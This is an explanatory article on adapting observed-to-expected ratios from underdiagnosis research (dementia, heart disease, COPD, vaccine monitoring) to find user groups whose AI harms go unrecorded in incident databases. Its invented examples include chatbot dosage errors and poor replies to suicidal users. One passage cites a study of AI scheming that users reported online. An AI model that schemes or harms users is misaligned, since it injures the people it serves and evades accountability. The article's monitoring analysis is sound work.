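# Using observed-to-expected ratios to look for under-reported AI harms among particular user groups

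## How an AI harm becomes a record, and what the ratio compares

The observed-to-expected ratio, a statistic from epidemiology and health-services research, divides the number of events recorded in a population by the number expected from a model or survey. Researchers use it to look for groups of patients whose illnesses doctors miss. If a group has far fewer recorded cases than its age, sex and other risks predict, some of its cases have probably been missed. AI incident databases collect reported harms involving AI systems from news stories, users or legally required reports. Like medical records, they can miss cases, because a harm is recorded only if somebody notices it, blames an AI system and tells someone. The ratio might therefore help find groups of users whose harms never reach the databases. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have calculated it for AI incidents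 by user group, so anyone who tries it is borrowing both the method and its assumptions from medicine.

### From harm to record

In an invented case, a mother in Ohio whose first language is Vietnamese asks a chatbot in English how much liquid painkiller to give her four-year-old. She describes the medicine's strength in a slightly unusual way, and the chatbot misreads it and gives double the right dose. The child vomits, sleeps badly and is well again two days later. Will this harm appear in an incident database?

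*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from an AI harm to a record as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

Detection means that the harm occurs and that somebody could notice it. The mother turned to the painkiller because her child already had a fever, so a bad night looks like more of the same illness. The company behind the chatbot is hardly more likely to notice the harm, because its automated monitors screen for content that breaks its policies, and a polite exchange about a children's medicine contains none. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that providers may be unable to detect some harms and then depend entirely on reports from the people affected. They cite an analysis of generative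 AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Suppose a pharmacist spots the double dose the next day. Attribution still requires someone to recognise it as an AI failure, and the mother may well conclude that she misread the answer or that her English was to blame. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI misbehaviour that users had posted about on X, lists among its limitations that less technical users may not realise that what they saw was worth reporting.

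Next, a record has to be made and kept. The clinic's note mentions an accidental double dose but not the chatbot, and the mother clears her chat history. Even if she keeps it, the record still has to reach someone who reports it, which is the disclosure filter. She would need to know that incident databases exist and write to one, in her second language, about giving her own child too much medicine. Sidhu and colleagues find little work on helping the public overcome such barriers. Others stay silent for different reasons. For instance, some developers' employers forbid them to share transcripts.

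Capture is the step at which a database picks up the report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, draws on three public repositories that rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. If a Vietnamese-language community newspaper runs the story, the repositories' editors could easily miss it.

Finally, the report must be in scope, meaning that it fits the database's definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers contribute to, accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", so the sick child's case would qualify. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" involving a person's health means death or serious harm, so one bad night does not count.

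Losses compound from one filter to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each filter lets through 70% of the harms that reach it. Of 1,000 harmful dosage errors, 700 pass detection, 490 attribution, 343 recording, 240 disclosure, 168 capture and 118 scope. About 12% of the errors reach the database, although no single filter looks severe. If each filter lets through 60% for a second group (also an invented number), 47 errors per 1,000 reach the database, well under half as many, though the rate at each filter is ten percentage points lower. The percentages can be multiplied even if the filters influence one another, provided that each is calculated only from the harms that passed the previous filter.

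Judging by aviation, reporting rates for AI incidents need not stay so low. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. To match that rate, six equal filters would each have to pass more than 98% of the incidents that reach them. In aviation, at least ten other systems supplement the main one, so if one person fails to report a bird strike, someone else's report may still record it. A wrong AI answer on a phone at home usually has only one witness, so there is usually no one else to report it.

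Mengesha and colleagues also describe which harms are likely to come to light. The most likely are acute, dramatic, novel events that plainly involve AI and harm an identifiable, vocal, English-speaking person with resources, in a regulated or fashionable sector. Their examples are a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and an autonomous vehicle in a fatal collision. Harms with a moderate chance leave a record but face obstacles at attribution or disclosure, as when victims of algorithmic bias have to go to court. The least likely are slow, diffuse harms to marginalised or remote people, in places where nobody keeps records and somebody has a reason to keep quiet. In their example, a lender outside the English-speaking world uses an AI system that gives people lower credit scores because of where they live. No claimant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the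 lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

This ranking is based on judgement, not measured pass rates, and the dosage error is hard to place in it. The harm is acute and comes from a consumer product, which makes a record more likely. But the victim is four years old, and the only witness has reasons not to report the error. In all 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the account comes from a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, never from a child.

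### What goes into the ratio

The observed count, O, is the number of harms of a defined kind that a database holds for a group in a defined period. The expected count, E, is the number of such harms the group should have had in that period, as estimated from a model, an audit or a survey. In an audit, investigators give the same system controlled or sampled inputs from each group and count its failures directly. The O/E ratio is O divided by E, and both counts must cover the same kind of harm, group and period. Reports can lag behind events by days to months, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes, so the O for a recent month is usually incomplete.

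Three further quantities determine O. Exposure is how much a group uses a system or is subject to it, in conversations, decisions or people. The harm rate is the number of true harms per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone recorded them. The recording probability is the chance that a harm that happened ends up as a record, in other words whatever the six filters leave. On average,

O = exposure × harm rate × recording probability.

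Under-reporting means that a harm has a low probability of being recorded, regardless of the stage at which it is lost. The term covers harms missed because an editor reads only English as well as harms that victims never mention, so it does not imply that the victim failed to report.

These quantities can differ widely. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Using OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data, they estimated the exposure at about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the number of harms rose while the harm rate fell from 0.6 to 0.33 per conversation. The estimates apply ChatGPT's rates to all other chatbots, and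 the researchers have only medium confidence in them. They also searched the incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. After removing duplicates and general trend stories, they found one individual harm in 2024 and four in 2025, or roughly one record per million bad responses in 2025.

That fraction depends heavily on the definition of harm. The recorded cases were suicides and other physical self-harm, whereas the estimate counts every failed reply, and most failed replies presumably injured nobody. If only deaths counted as harm, the recording probability would be far higher. No single recording probability therefore applies to everything in a database.

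Drug-safety specialists also distinguish between harms and reports of harms. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* treats a side effect's reporting rate as a rough proxy for how often patients experience and report it, not as its incidence.

Most AI harms probably go unrecorded in every group, so comparing groups' O/E ratios is usually more informative than looking at one ratio alone. To get the relative O/E ratio, the analyst divides a group's O/E ratio by that of a reference group, usually the one whose harms are best recorded.

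### Doubting the model or doubting the records

In clinical prediction, researchers use the ratio to test models. A risk model gives each patient a probability of having or developing a disease. The sum of those probabilities is E, the expected number of cases, so E is two for ten patients at 20% each. Comparing E with the number of cases that occurred is called calibration-in-the-large. It tests only whether the predictions are right on average, so a model can pass while ranking individual patients badly.

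*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calculates the O/E ratio for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. The O/E ratio was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29), so the model's probabilities added up to only about 353, and ADNEX had underestimated the risk. A ratio below 1 ordinarily means that a model overestimates the risk. Both interpretations follow the convention of treating the recorded outcomes as correct and attributing any discrepancy to the model.

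Work on differences between groups mostly keeps this convention. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) averages outcome minus predicted risk within a subgroup and treats a negative result as systematic overprediction. It makes an exception when doctors treat the patients a model flags and the treatment prevents the disease, because outcomes then fall below predictions even though the model was right about the untreated risk. An AI company that added safeguards for one group of users after a warning would produce the same pattern.

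Studies of underdiagnosis use the same ratio but attribute a shortfall to missed diagnoses rather than to errors in the model. *Expected and diagnosed rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia* (Mattke, Jun and colleagues, 2023) compared the number of diagnoses in claims to Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, with the number that a model predicted. It treated the ratio as a detection rate, the share of expected cases that doctors had diagnosed. NHS England routinely publishes a similar figure. Its *Primary Care Dementia Data, June 2026* (2026) reports that family doctors' records on 30 June 2026 held a diagnosis for 66.2% of the estimated number of people with dementia aged 65 and over. A statistician validating a risk model would take a ratio of 0.66 to mean that the model predicts about 50% more cases than exist, whereas the health service takes it to mean that about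 a third of people with dementia lack a diagnosis.

The O/E ratio alone cannot show whether the records are missing cases or the group suffers less harm than the model predicts. If E equals exposure times the true harm rate, those two terms cancel in the formula and the ratio equals the recording probability. But if the model overestimates the group's harm rate, E is too high, which also lowers the ratio.

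Vaccine monitoring is the closest precedent for AI incidents, because its O also consists of reports that people chose to send in. In *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025) describe how manufacturers of COVID-19 vaccines compared such reports with the number of events they would expect without the vaccine. The manufacturers were looking for ratios above 1, a possible sign of a side effect. Since some cases surely went unreported, they recalculated the ratios assuming that only 50% or 25% of cases had been reported, which doubles or quadruples O. Serradell and colleagues doubt that under-reporting was as common as usual when the vaccines were so widely in the news. Publicity can raise the probability that a harm is recorded without changing the harm rate. In *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination,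 Germany*, a ratio significantly below 1 means only that the authorities recorded fewer reports than expected. This interpretation is a sensible starting point for AI incidents because it leaves open whether there were fewer cases or fewer of them were reported.

Mattke and colleagues had grounds for treating their ratio as a detection rate. They built their model on a national survey that assessed participants' cognition, so the expected count did not depend on the diagnoses it was compared with. When tested on a later wave of the survey, the model predicted dementia in 8.2% of people, while the assessments found it in 7.8%. Even so, the ratio for dementia in Medicare as a whole was 1.10 for 2017 to 2019, and a true detection rate cannot exceed 1. The researchers attributed the excess to overdiagnosis, but the model's estimate could just as easily have been somewhat low.

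A model trained on the faulty records is not independent of their errors. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated a population in which one group is tested less often. A standard model expected too few cases in that group, giving an O/E ratio of 1.34, and a correction that used the history of test results brought the ratio to 1.02. They say the problem can't be solved without such auxiliary data, because predictors and recorded outcomes alone can't show who has been missed. An analyst of AI harms faces a similar problem when using a transferred rate, which is an expected rate taken from the reference group's records and applied to another group, because any harms missing from those records are also missing from E.

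E has to be right for the particular group as well as independent of the records. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk from a US health survey that combines interviews with laboratory data. A model that ignored race and ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. England's estimate of how many people have dementia comes from a dedicated population study. The King's Fund's *Delivering care for people with dementia* notes that this estimate accounts for age and sex but not ethnicity or deprivation, which put some people at higher risk. In an area with many such people, E is too small, so the diagnosis rate looks better than it is.

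Suppose a model predicts 200 harmful dosage errors in a year among people who write to a chatbot in English as a second language, and a database contains 20. The ratio is 0.1. Nine in ten harms may have gone unrecorded. The prediction could also be too high, because these users ask chatbots about medicines less often than assumed or check the answers with a relative who is a nurse. Before trusting the 200 over the 20, an analyst would need evidence that the model's assumptions hold for this group.

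## What the ratio has found in studies of underdiagnosis

Mattke and colleagues faced this choice between prediction and records with claims data covering most of the older US population, 41.2 million people aged 65 and over who had Medicare from 2017 to 2019. They counted a person as diagnosed if providers had billed for dementia on at least two separate days in those three years, and they excluded vague billing codes that are often wrong. Including those codes would have raised the overall O/E ratio from 1.10 to 1.23.

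Mattke and colleagues based their expected count on the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that includes short tests of memory and arithmetic. Participants are classified by their scores as having normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia. The researchers modelled how these categories vary with age, sex, race and ethnicity, year, and whether a person also has Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Medicare holds the same details about its members, so they could apply the model to all 41.2 million. Because the model includes race and ethnicity, E is higher for groups that did worse on the survey's tests.

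| Group | Recorded dementia | Expected dementia | O/E ratio | Relative O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (non-Hispanic) | 9.3% | 6.8% | 1.37 | 1 (reference) |
| Black | 12.2% | 17.5% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Hispanic | 11.2% | 14.8% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Other or unknown | 7.1% | 11.2% | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Recorded dementia is more common among Black Americans than White Americans, and the recorded rates alone give no reason to look for missing cases. Claims from traditional Medicare for 2015 to 2021 show the same pattern, which BMJ Group's *Rates highest among black beneficiaries and those living in more deprived neighborhoods* presents as a greater burden of disease. The O/E ratio reverses the comparison. Recorded dementia was 1.3 times as common in Black as in White beneficiaries, but expected dementia was 2.6 times as common, so the O/E ratio for Black beneficiaries was about half that for White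 beneficiaries. The comparison by income also reversed. Doctors had recorded dementia in 21.3% of people who also had Medicaid and 7.9% of those who did not, but the O/E ratios were 0.86 and 1.24. Similarly, the group with the most recorded harms per person in an incident database might also have the largest share of harms missing.

The reversal depends on the factor of 2.6. Kim, Glymour and colleagues (2025), in *Improving accuracy in the estimation of probable dementia*, estimated that dementia is nearly twice as common among African Americans as among White Americans. With a factor of 2, the relative O/E ratio would be 0.66. It would reach 1, meaning no gap, only if the factor were 1.3.

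The White ratio of 1.37 is a reason to doubt E. It means that doctors had diagnosed roughly 790,000 more White beneficiaries than the model predicted. Overdiagnosis could explain this, as it could the overall ratio of 1.10, but Mattke and colleagues concede that the model may predict too little dementia. It predicted that 8.6% of all beneficiaries would have dementia, whereas two other estimates for Americans aged 65 and over are 10.0% and 11.3%. Raising every group's E in proportion to match the higher estimate would lower the White ratio to about 1.04 and the Black ratio to about 0.53. White beneficiaries would then appear to have about the right number of diagnoses rather than too many, and the share of diagnoses missing among Black beneficiaries would appear to be nearly half rather than three in ten. The relative O/E ratio would still be 0.51, because an error that multiplies every group's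 E by the same factor cancels out.

Mattke and colleagues also examined mild cognitive impairment, a stage that often precedes dementia. The overall ratio was 0.08, so about 7.4 million of 8 million expected cases had no diagnosis. The ratio was 0.10 for White beneficiaries and 0.04 for Black beneficiaries, which gives a relative ratio of 0.4. Records for White beneficiaries, the reference group, were missing nine in ten expected cases, so the relative ratio does not measure how complete either group's records are.

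Genentech, part of the drug and diagnostics group Roche, funded the study and employed one of its authors. The other authors had full control of the analysis, according to the paper, but such a company can gain from evidence that early cases go undiagnosed. Still, the estimate of 8 million has outside support, because a widely used meta-analysis implies 7.95 million.

### Does the dementia test work equally well for everyone?

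An error in E that differs between groups biases the comparison of their ratios. Mattke and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's classification may label too many people from minority groups as having dementia, which would explain part of these groups' lower ratios.

The scoring makes this plausible. *Estimates of the Association of Dementia With US Mortality Levels* describes a 27-point test in which participants recall ten words immediately and again later, repeatedly subtract seven, and count backwards. Anyone who scores six or lower is classified as having dementia. The cut-off is the same regardless of education, although someone who left school at twelve could lose several points on the arithmetic without having dementia.

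*Comparison of methods for algorithmic classification of dementia status* (2019) compared this classification and four others with an expert panel's diagnoses of 760 of the survey's participants, made after detailed in-person assessments. Among people without dementia, the scoring correctly classified 91% of White participants as not having it, but only 61% of Black and 71% of Hispanic participants. It was correct for 95% of those who had finished high school and 70% of those who had not. Among people with dementia, it identified 81% of Black participants and 72% of White participants. The higher rates of false positives and detected cases among Black participants both raise E for Black people relative to White people.

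These error rates do not apply directly to Medicare. If the scoring wrongly labelled 39% of healthy Black beneficiaries, the dementia rate would be far higher than the 17.5% in Mattke and colleagues' model. Only 140 of the 760 participants were Black, and the sample included an unusually large number of people with poor cognition, in whom mistakes are more likely. Reweighting the sample to resemble the older population raised the overall share of healthy people correctly classified from 83% to 97%, but substantial differences between groups remained.

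Even small differences in how often a test wrongly labels healthy people can distort the ratio. In an invented example, suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups have dementia and that doctors have recorded it in 9%. The test catches 75% of true cases in both groups, but wrongly labels 2% of healthy people in one and 8% in the other. It therefore labels 9.3% of the first group as having dementia (7.5% correctly and 1.8% wrongly) and 14.7% of the second (7.5% and 7.2%). Dividing the recorded 9% by these figures gives O/E ratios of 0.97 and 0.61. The second group appears to be badly underdiagnosed, although doctors recorded dementia equally well in both.

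This has probably happened in part with the Medicare figures. In *Racial disparities and temporal trends in dementia misdiagnosis risk*, Gianattasio, Prather and colleagues (2019) used the same survey but chose a classification with similar accuracy across racial groups, then looked up each participant's own Medicare claims. Between 2000 and 2010, Black participants still had roughly double the risk of underdiagnosis. This supports the direction of Mattke and colleagues' finding more than its size, because doubling the risk of being missed does not necessarily halve the O/E ratio. For example, if doctors missed 20% of cases in one group and 40% in another (invented numbers), they would have found 80% and 60%, giving a relative ratio of 0.75.

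Researchers have since developed classifications for comparing racial groups, as in *Development of Algorithmic Dementia Ascertainment for Racial/Ethnic Disparities Research* (2020). Kim and colleagues further improved accuracy for Black and Hispanic participants by adjusting the short tests to agree with an hour-long assessment. But a classification can be equally accurate across races and still misestimate how dementia differs by education. *Assessing the 10/66 dementia classification algorithm* compared five methods with clinical diagnoses and found that all of them exaggerated how much more common dementia is among less educated people, though its sample was too small to measure the error precisely.

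Comparing people's test scores only with those of others who have similar schooling removes unfair differences, but it can also remove real ones. *Prevalence and progress of underdiagnosis of probable dementia* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divided participants from 19 European countries by age, sex and education and set a separate cut-off for each subgroup, 1.5 standard deviations below its average score. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of every subgroup falls below that line, whether its members are 62 or 92. The method therefore hides real differences in dementia between subgroups, and E will be too low wherever the disease is truly common. An auditor who graded a chatbot's Vietnamese answers against the average Vietnamese answer would make the same mistake, because uniformly bad answers would look normal.

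In *Inequities in Dementia Diagnosis*, Miguel, Martins-Teixeira and colleagues (2026) handled the problem better in Brazil. They used only healthy participants to work out the expected score at each age and level of schooling. They counted a low score as dementia only if the person also had trouble with everyday tasks such as managing money, or if other evidence pointed to decline. The method could therefore find more cases in a group that really had more. Of the 392 people they classified as having dementia, 83% had no diagnosis. Among those who could not read, 94% had none. O is the weak point because the researchers knew of a diagnosis only if participants reported it, and people with dementia may have forgotten what a doctor told them or never understood the term.

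### Missed disease or missing records?

English family doctors keep registers of patients with common conditions, and part of their pay depends on it. *Variations in cardiovascular disease under-diagnosis in England* (Soljak, Samarasundera and colleagues, 2011) compared the number of patients on these registers in April 2007 with the number a model predicted for each of 351 local authorities. For England as a whole, the O/E ratio was 0.57 for coronary heart disease, 0.58 for stroke and 0.37 for high blood pressure.

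All three expected counts came from the Health Survey for England, a national household survey, but they measure different things. For high blood pressure, survey staff took readings, so E includes people who did not know they had it. For heart disease and stroke, interviewers asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the condition, so E includes only people who reported a diagnosis. People with undiagnosed heart disease are therefore not counted in E and cannot account for the 43% of cases missing from the registers.

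Soljak and colleagues recognise this puzzle and suggest how diagnoses came to be missing from practice records. Practices did not always search their files for old diagnoses, staff had to enter hospital diagnoses by hand, and patients who moved often, as many Londoners do, could wait a long time before a new practice added their history. Faulty memory explains only a little of the puzzle, since in an earlier study of older British men, 10.1% reported a diagnosis of angina and 8.9% had one in their doctor's records, a ratio of 0.88.

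Some of the losses may have occurred during the research itself. The registers list patients by practice, whereas the model predicted cases by place of residence, so Soljak and colleagues had to reassign patients to the areas where they lived. They left out areas with fewer than 50 patients. The paper gives the prevalence of heart disease on the registers as 3.44%, but after the reassignment it was 2.57%. With the first figure, the O/E ratio would be about 0.76 instead of 0.57. In the lowest-scoring areas the ratio for heart disease was 0.04. A fault in the data is a more plausible explanation than practices having registered only one in 25 of the people who said a doctor had diagnosed them. Soljak and colleagues were reassured that registered heart disease exceeded the prediction in only three areas, but if a quarter of the registered cases are missing from O, it will rarely exceed any prediction.

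The ratio of 0.37 for high blood pressure combines undiagnosed patients with those who were diagnosed but are missing from the registers, and it cannot be used to separate them. Undiagnosed patients need their blood pressure measured, whereas adding the others to the registers is clerical work, such as finding an old letter that records the diagnosis.

Studies of AI harms would face the same choice of how to estimate the expected count. A survey asking people whether a chatbot had harmed them would count only harms they had noticed and blamed on the chatbot. Dividing recorded incidents by that count would show how many of those harms never reach a database, but not how many harms went unrecognised. An audit would also count failures that users had overlooked, so it would usually give a lower ratio for the same records.

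### Similar totals, opposite patterns

Barr, Head and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the hidden burden*, used surveys from 2011 to 2019 instead of the registers. In these surveys, the same people took a test and said whether a doctor or nurse had ever diagnosed them. The test was a blood sample for diabetes, a set of readings for high blood pressure and a short questionnaire for depression. Barr and colleagues estimated that 22% of people with diabetes (in 2019), 23% of those with high blood pressure and 64% of those with depression had no diagnosis.

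For high blood pressure, this means 77% of cases had a diagnosis, about twice the share in Soljak and colleagues' study. Diagnosis may have improved in the years between the studies, but much of the difference probably comes from the definition of O. Barr and colleagues counted a patient who remembered a diagnosis as diagnosed, even if the practice had never registered it.

The depression figure shows how much a poor test can inflate the expected count. Barr and colleagues cite an estimate that only 48% of the people their questionnaire flags have clinical depression. Allowing for this lowers the undiagnosed share for 2014 from 66% to 49%. The share was 36% in a dedicated psychiatric survey that year.

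As a check, Barr and colleagues also divided registered cases by the survey's estimate of total cases, much as Soljak and colleagues had done. For diabetes and high blood pressure, the geographical pattern reversed. Londoners with high blood pressure were more likely than people elsewhere to have a diagnosis according to their own answers, but less likely according to their doctors' registers. Londoners may be wrong about their diagnoses, London practices may record fewer of them, or some patients may have been diagnosed privately or abroad. The data cannot show which explanation is right, so the choice of O could change which parts of the country a health official funds to look for undiagnosed patients.

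*Estimating the burden of underdiagnosis within England* (Anosova, Head and colleagues, 2025), a study by an overlapping team, used deaths instead of surveys. The team looked for people whose death certificates mentioned a disease that appeared nowhere in their earlier medical records. Dividing the number of such deaths by the death rate among undiagnosed patients gives the number of people living with the disease undiagnosed. For example, using invented numbers, if 50 people die this way in a year, there are 1,000 undiagnosed patients if the death rate is 5%, but only 500 if it is 10%. Nobody can directly observe the death rate among undiagnosed patients, so the team assumed that it equals the death rate in the first year after diagnosis.

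When researchers applied the method to 1.3 million patients and 11 conditions, the undiagnosed share in 2018 ranged from 16% for stroke to 69% for prostate cancer. Underdiagnosis was not consistently higher in poorer areas. It was higher in more deprived areas for heart disease and type 2 diabetes, but higher in less deprived areas for stroke and for anxiety or depression. The other seven conditions showed no clear relationship. Disadvantaged groups may therefore not have the lowest recording probability for every type of AI harm.

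For diabetes, the national total was 24%, close to Barr and colleagues' 22%. But when Anosova and colleagues compared their estimates with survey-based ones across 191 health planning areas, the correlation was −0.55, so areas with high estimates by one method tended to have low estimates by the other. In the deaths data, deprived people with diabetes were more likely to be undiagnosed, while in the surveys they were slightly less likely. For high blood pressure, there was no correlation between the two sets of estimates.

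Both methods have weaknesses that could produce this. Survey participants may misremember or misunderstand a diagnosis. Doctors who fill in death certificates often rely on the patient's medical records, so a disease missing from the records may be missing from the certificate too. The deaths method also works best for diseases that kill many people, so it is poorly suited to high blood pressure and depression. These weaknesses would not have been visible in the national totals. Anyone who took the agreement between those totals as validation would have had false confidence in the comparison between groups, which is what matters for finding under-reporting.

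### Lung disease in London

Sometimes a group's recorded rate is very low and there are good arguments both for underdiagnosis and for a truly lower rate of disease. Gilkes, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Ethnic differences in smoking intensity and COPD risk*, studied the family-practice records of a million adults in four London boroughs. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lasting obstruction of the airways, and smoking is its main risk factor in Britain. Doctors had recorded it in 3.2% of White British adults and 0.3% of Black African adults. After adjustment for age, sex, deprivation, asthma and smoking status, the odds of a recorded diagnosis were still a third as high for Black African adults as for White British adults (odds ratio 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.38).

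The comparison by Gilkes and colleagues resembles a relative O/E ratio, although they did not calculate one. In effect, it uses White British rates as a transferred rate, comparing the cases recorded among Black Africans with the number they would have if those rates applied to people of the same age and smoking history. Because the disease is uncommon, the odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates. Gilkes and colleagues concluded that White British and Irish people are more susceptible to the disease, but researchers of underdiagnosis might conclude that doctors miss two-thirds of Black African cases.

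Some details support them. Among men who had ever smoked, Black Africans averaged 7.7 cigarettes a day and White British men 11.4. Adjusting for the number of cigarettes instead of smoking status raised the odds ratio only to 0.38, but this measure leaves out how many years people smoked and how deeply they inhaled. The gap was also much wider among people who had smoked (odds ratio 0.22) than among those who never had (0.63). If doctors were overlooking Black African patients because they didn't fit the image of a heavy smoker, we would expect the gap to be wider among people who had never smoked.

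Gilkes and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors have diagnosed only about half of COPD cases in England, so detection could differ a lot between groups. A breathing test confirmed the diagnosis in 55% of White British patients but only 29% of Black African patients. Black Africans still had a much lower rate of COPD when the researchers counted only confirmed cases, and the researchers took this as evidence that misdiagnosis had not distorted their results. But this check can only remove wrong diagnoses, not add patients whom nobody tested, and it could make the bias worse if doctors order fewer breathing tests for Black African patients. Gilkes and colleagues list differences in detection as a subject for further research.

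To settle the question, researchers would have to give breathing tests to a random sample of each group, including people with no diagnosis and no complaints. Adjusting the same records further would not be enough.

### What made the stronger studies credible

The dementia survey came close to doing this, because its staff tested people whether or not a doctor suspected anything. Soljak and colleagues also chose a survey-based model to keep E independent of the registers, after an earlier study of English heart disease took its expected count from general practice records. But independence alone was not enough. The dementia findings became convincing only after researchers compared the test with clinical examinations in each racial group, found it less accurate for some of them, and repeated the analysis with a fairer test.

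That repeat analysis also linked each person's test result to their medical claims, so Gianattasio and colleagues could count missed and mistaken diagnoses separately. These errors can cancel out in an O/E ratio. If 100 people in a group have dementia and doctors miss 30 of them but wrongly diagnose 30 others (invented numbers), the ratio is 1.0. Gianattasio and colleagues found that mistaken diagnoses had become more common among both Black and White participants. Doctors could therefore have missed many cases among White people in Medicare as a whole, even though the ratio for that group was 1.37.

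Linked data can also show when people were diagnosed and what might have delayed the diagnosis. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities* followed 3,429 people whom the same American survey had classified as having dementia. A diagnosis counted as timely if it appeared in Medicare claims between three years before and one year after the interview that first indicated dementia. After adjusting for demographics and health, the odds of a timely diagnosis were 29% lower for Black people and 39% lower for Hispanic people than for White people. Education accounted for 48% of the difference between Black and White participants. Less schooling may make it harder to get a diagnosis, but it can also lower scores on a memory and arithmetic test, so some of the people without a timely diagnosis may not have had dementia.

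Barr and colleagues recommend a similar link for England between survey participants' blood tests or blood-pressure readings and their medical records. This link would show whether Londoners who report a diagnosis also have it in their records, and therefore which of the two contradictory maps to believe.

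## What a low ratio means when harm and recording both differ

The arithmetic of the O/E ratio shows why adding more incident records can't make up for the lack of a linked survey.

For a group with exposure n, harm rate h and recording probability d, O is about n × h × d. The analyst doesn't know h and has to use an estimate, h′, which makes the expected count n × h′. Dividing O by E cancels the exposure:

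O/E = d × (h / h′)

If h′ is half the true rate, the ratio is 2d instead of d, and the group's harms look twice as well recorded as they are.

For the relative O/E ratio, divide the result for group g by the result for the reference group r:

Relative O/E = (d_g / d_r) × [(h_g / h′_g) / (h_r / h′_r)]

The first factor is the ratio of the two recording probabilities, which is what the analyst wants to know. The second compares the errors in the expected rates. It equals 1 if the model's expected harm rates are wrong by the same proportion for both groups, even if that proportion is large.

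Two more errors belong in the formula. The exposure figure may be wrong, so call it n′. And some records describe harms that never happened or that AI did not cause. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, accordingly split each group's reports into those from people who suffered the harm and those from people who did not. If f is the number of false records per unit of exposure, then O is about n × (h × d + f), and

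O/E = (n / n′) × (h / h′) × (d + f / h)

The last term, f / h, is the number of false records per true harm. It has the same effect on the ratio as a higher recording probability.

Epidemiologists usually want to know how much more often one group falls ill than another, so they hope that recording is equal in both groups and cancels out of the ratio. In simulations for *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, missed infections biased the results by only 1% to 3% when they were equally common among vaccinated and unvaccinated people and nobody was wrongly recorded as infected. Unequal recording causes more bias. Finnish children who had received Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine, had 12.67 times the rate of narcolepsy of other children before any correction for bias. *Application of Probabilistic Multiple-Bias Analyses to a Cohort-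 and a Case-Control Study* allowed for the possibility that doctors were more likely to detect narcolepsy in vaccinated children, and the median estimate fell to 5.48. That correction depends on an assumption about recording, whereas looking for under-reported AI harms requires an assumption about how much harm each group suffers.

### Three invented groups

Suppose that three groups each have a million conversations with a chatbot. All the numbers in the table are invented.

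| Group | True harms | Recording probability | Records (O) | O/E with A's recorded rate transferred | O/E with true harm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| B | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| C | 500 | 10% | 50 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Group A has 100 records per million conversations, and an analyst uses that as the expected rate for every group. Group B also has 100 records per million, so its ratio is 1.0, even though its harms are half as likely as A's to reach the database. Group C has a ratio of 0.5 and looks under-reported, but its harms are as likely as A's to reach the database. It has fewer records because it has fewer harms.

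If E is calculated from the true harm rates, it is 1,000 for A, 2,000 for B and 500 for C. Each group's ratio then equals its recording probability, so B's ratio is half of A's, and C's is the same as A's.

To correct the first analysis, auditors would have to measure the true harm rate in groups B and C as well as in A. Suppose they measured only A, established that its true rate is 1 harm per 1,000 conversations, and the analyst applied that rate to every group. E would be 1,000 for each group, and the ratios would be 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.05 for C. Harms in B would still appear to be recorded as well as those in A, and harms in C half as well.

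When the analyst transfers a single rate, the relative O/E ratio only compares records per million conversations, which can be done without calculating an expected count. Group B's 100 records could come from 2,000 harms recorded at 5%, 500 at 20% or 4,000 at 2.5%. Researchers call this the benchmark problem. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) examines it in residents' reports of damaged street trees and similar hazards. The paper proves that reported incidents can't distinguish a neighbourhood with few problems from one that reports few of them, unless the data include more information, such as repeat reports of the same incident.

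A more elaborate statistical model of the counts has the same problem. If an analyst adds users' first language to a regression and finds that it predicts fewer records, this could reflect less harm or less recording. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) shows that its own model can't automatically identify which of the two a variable influences. That requires outside information, such as a set of observations with complete records.

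### When more harm hides less recording

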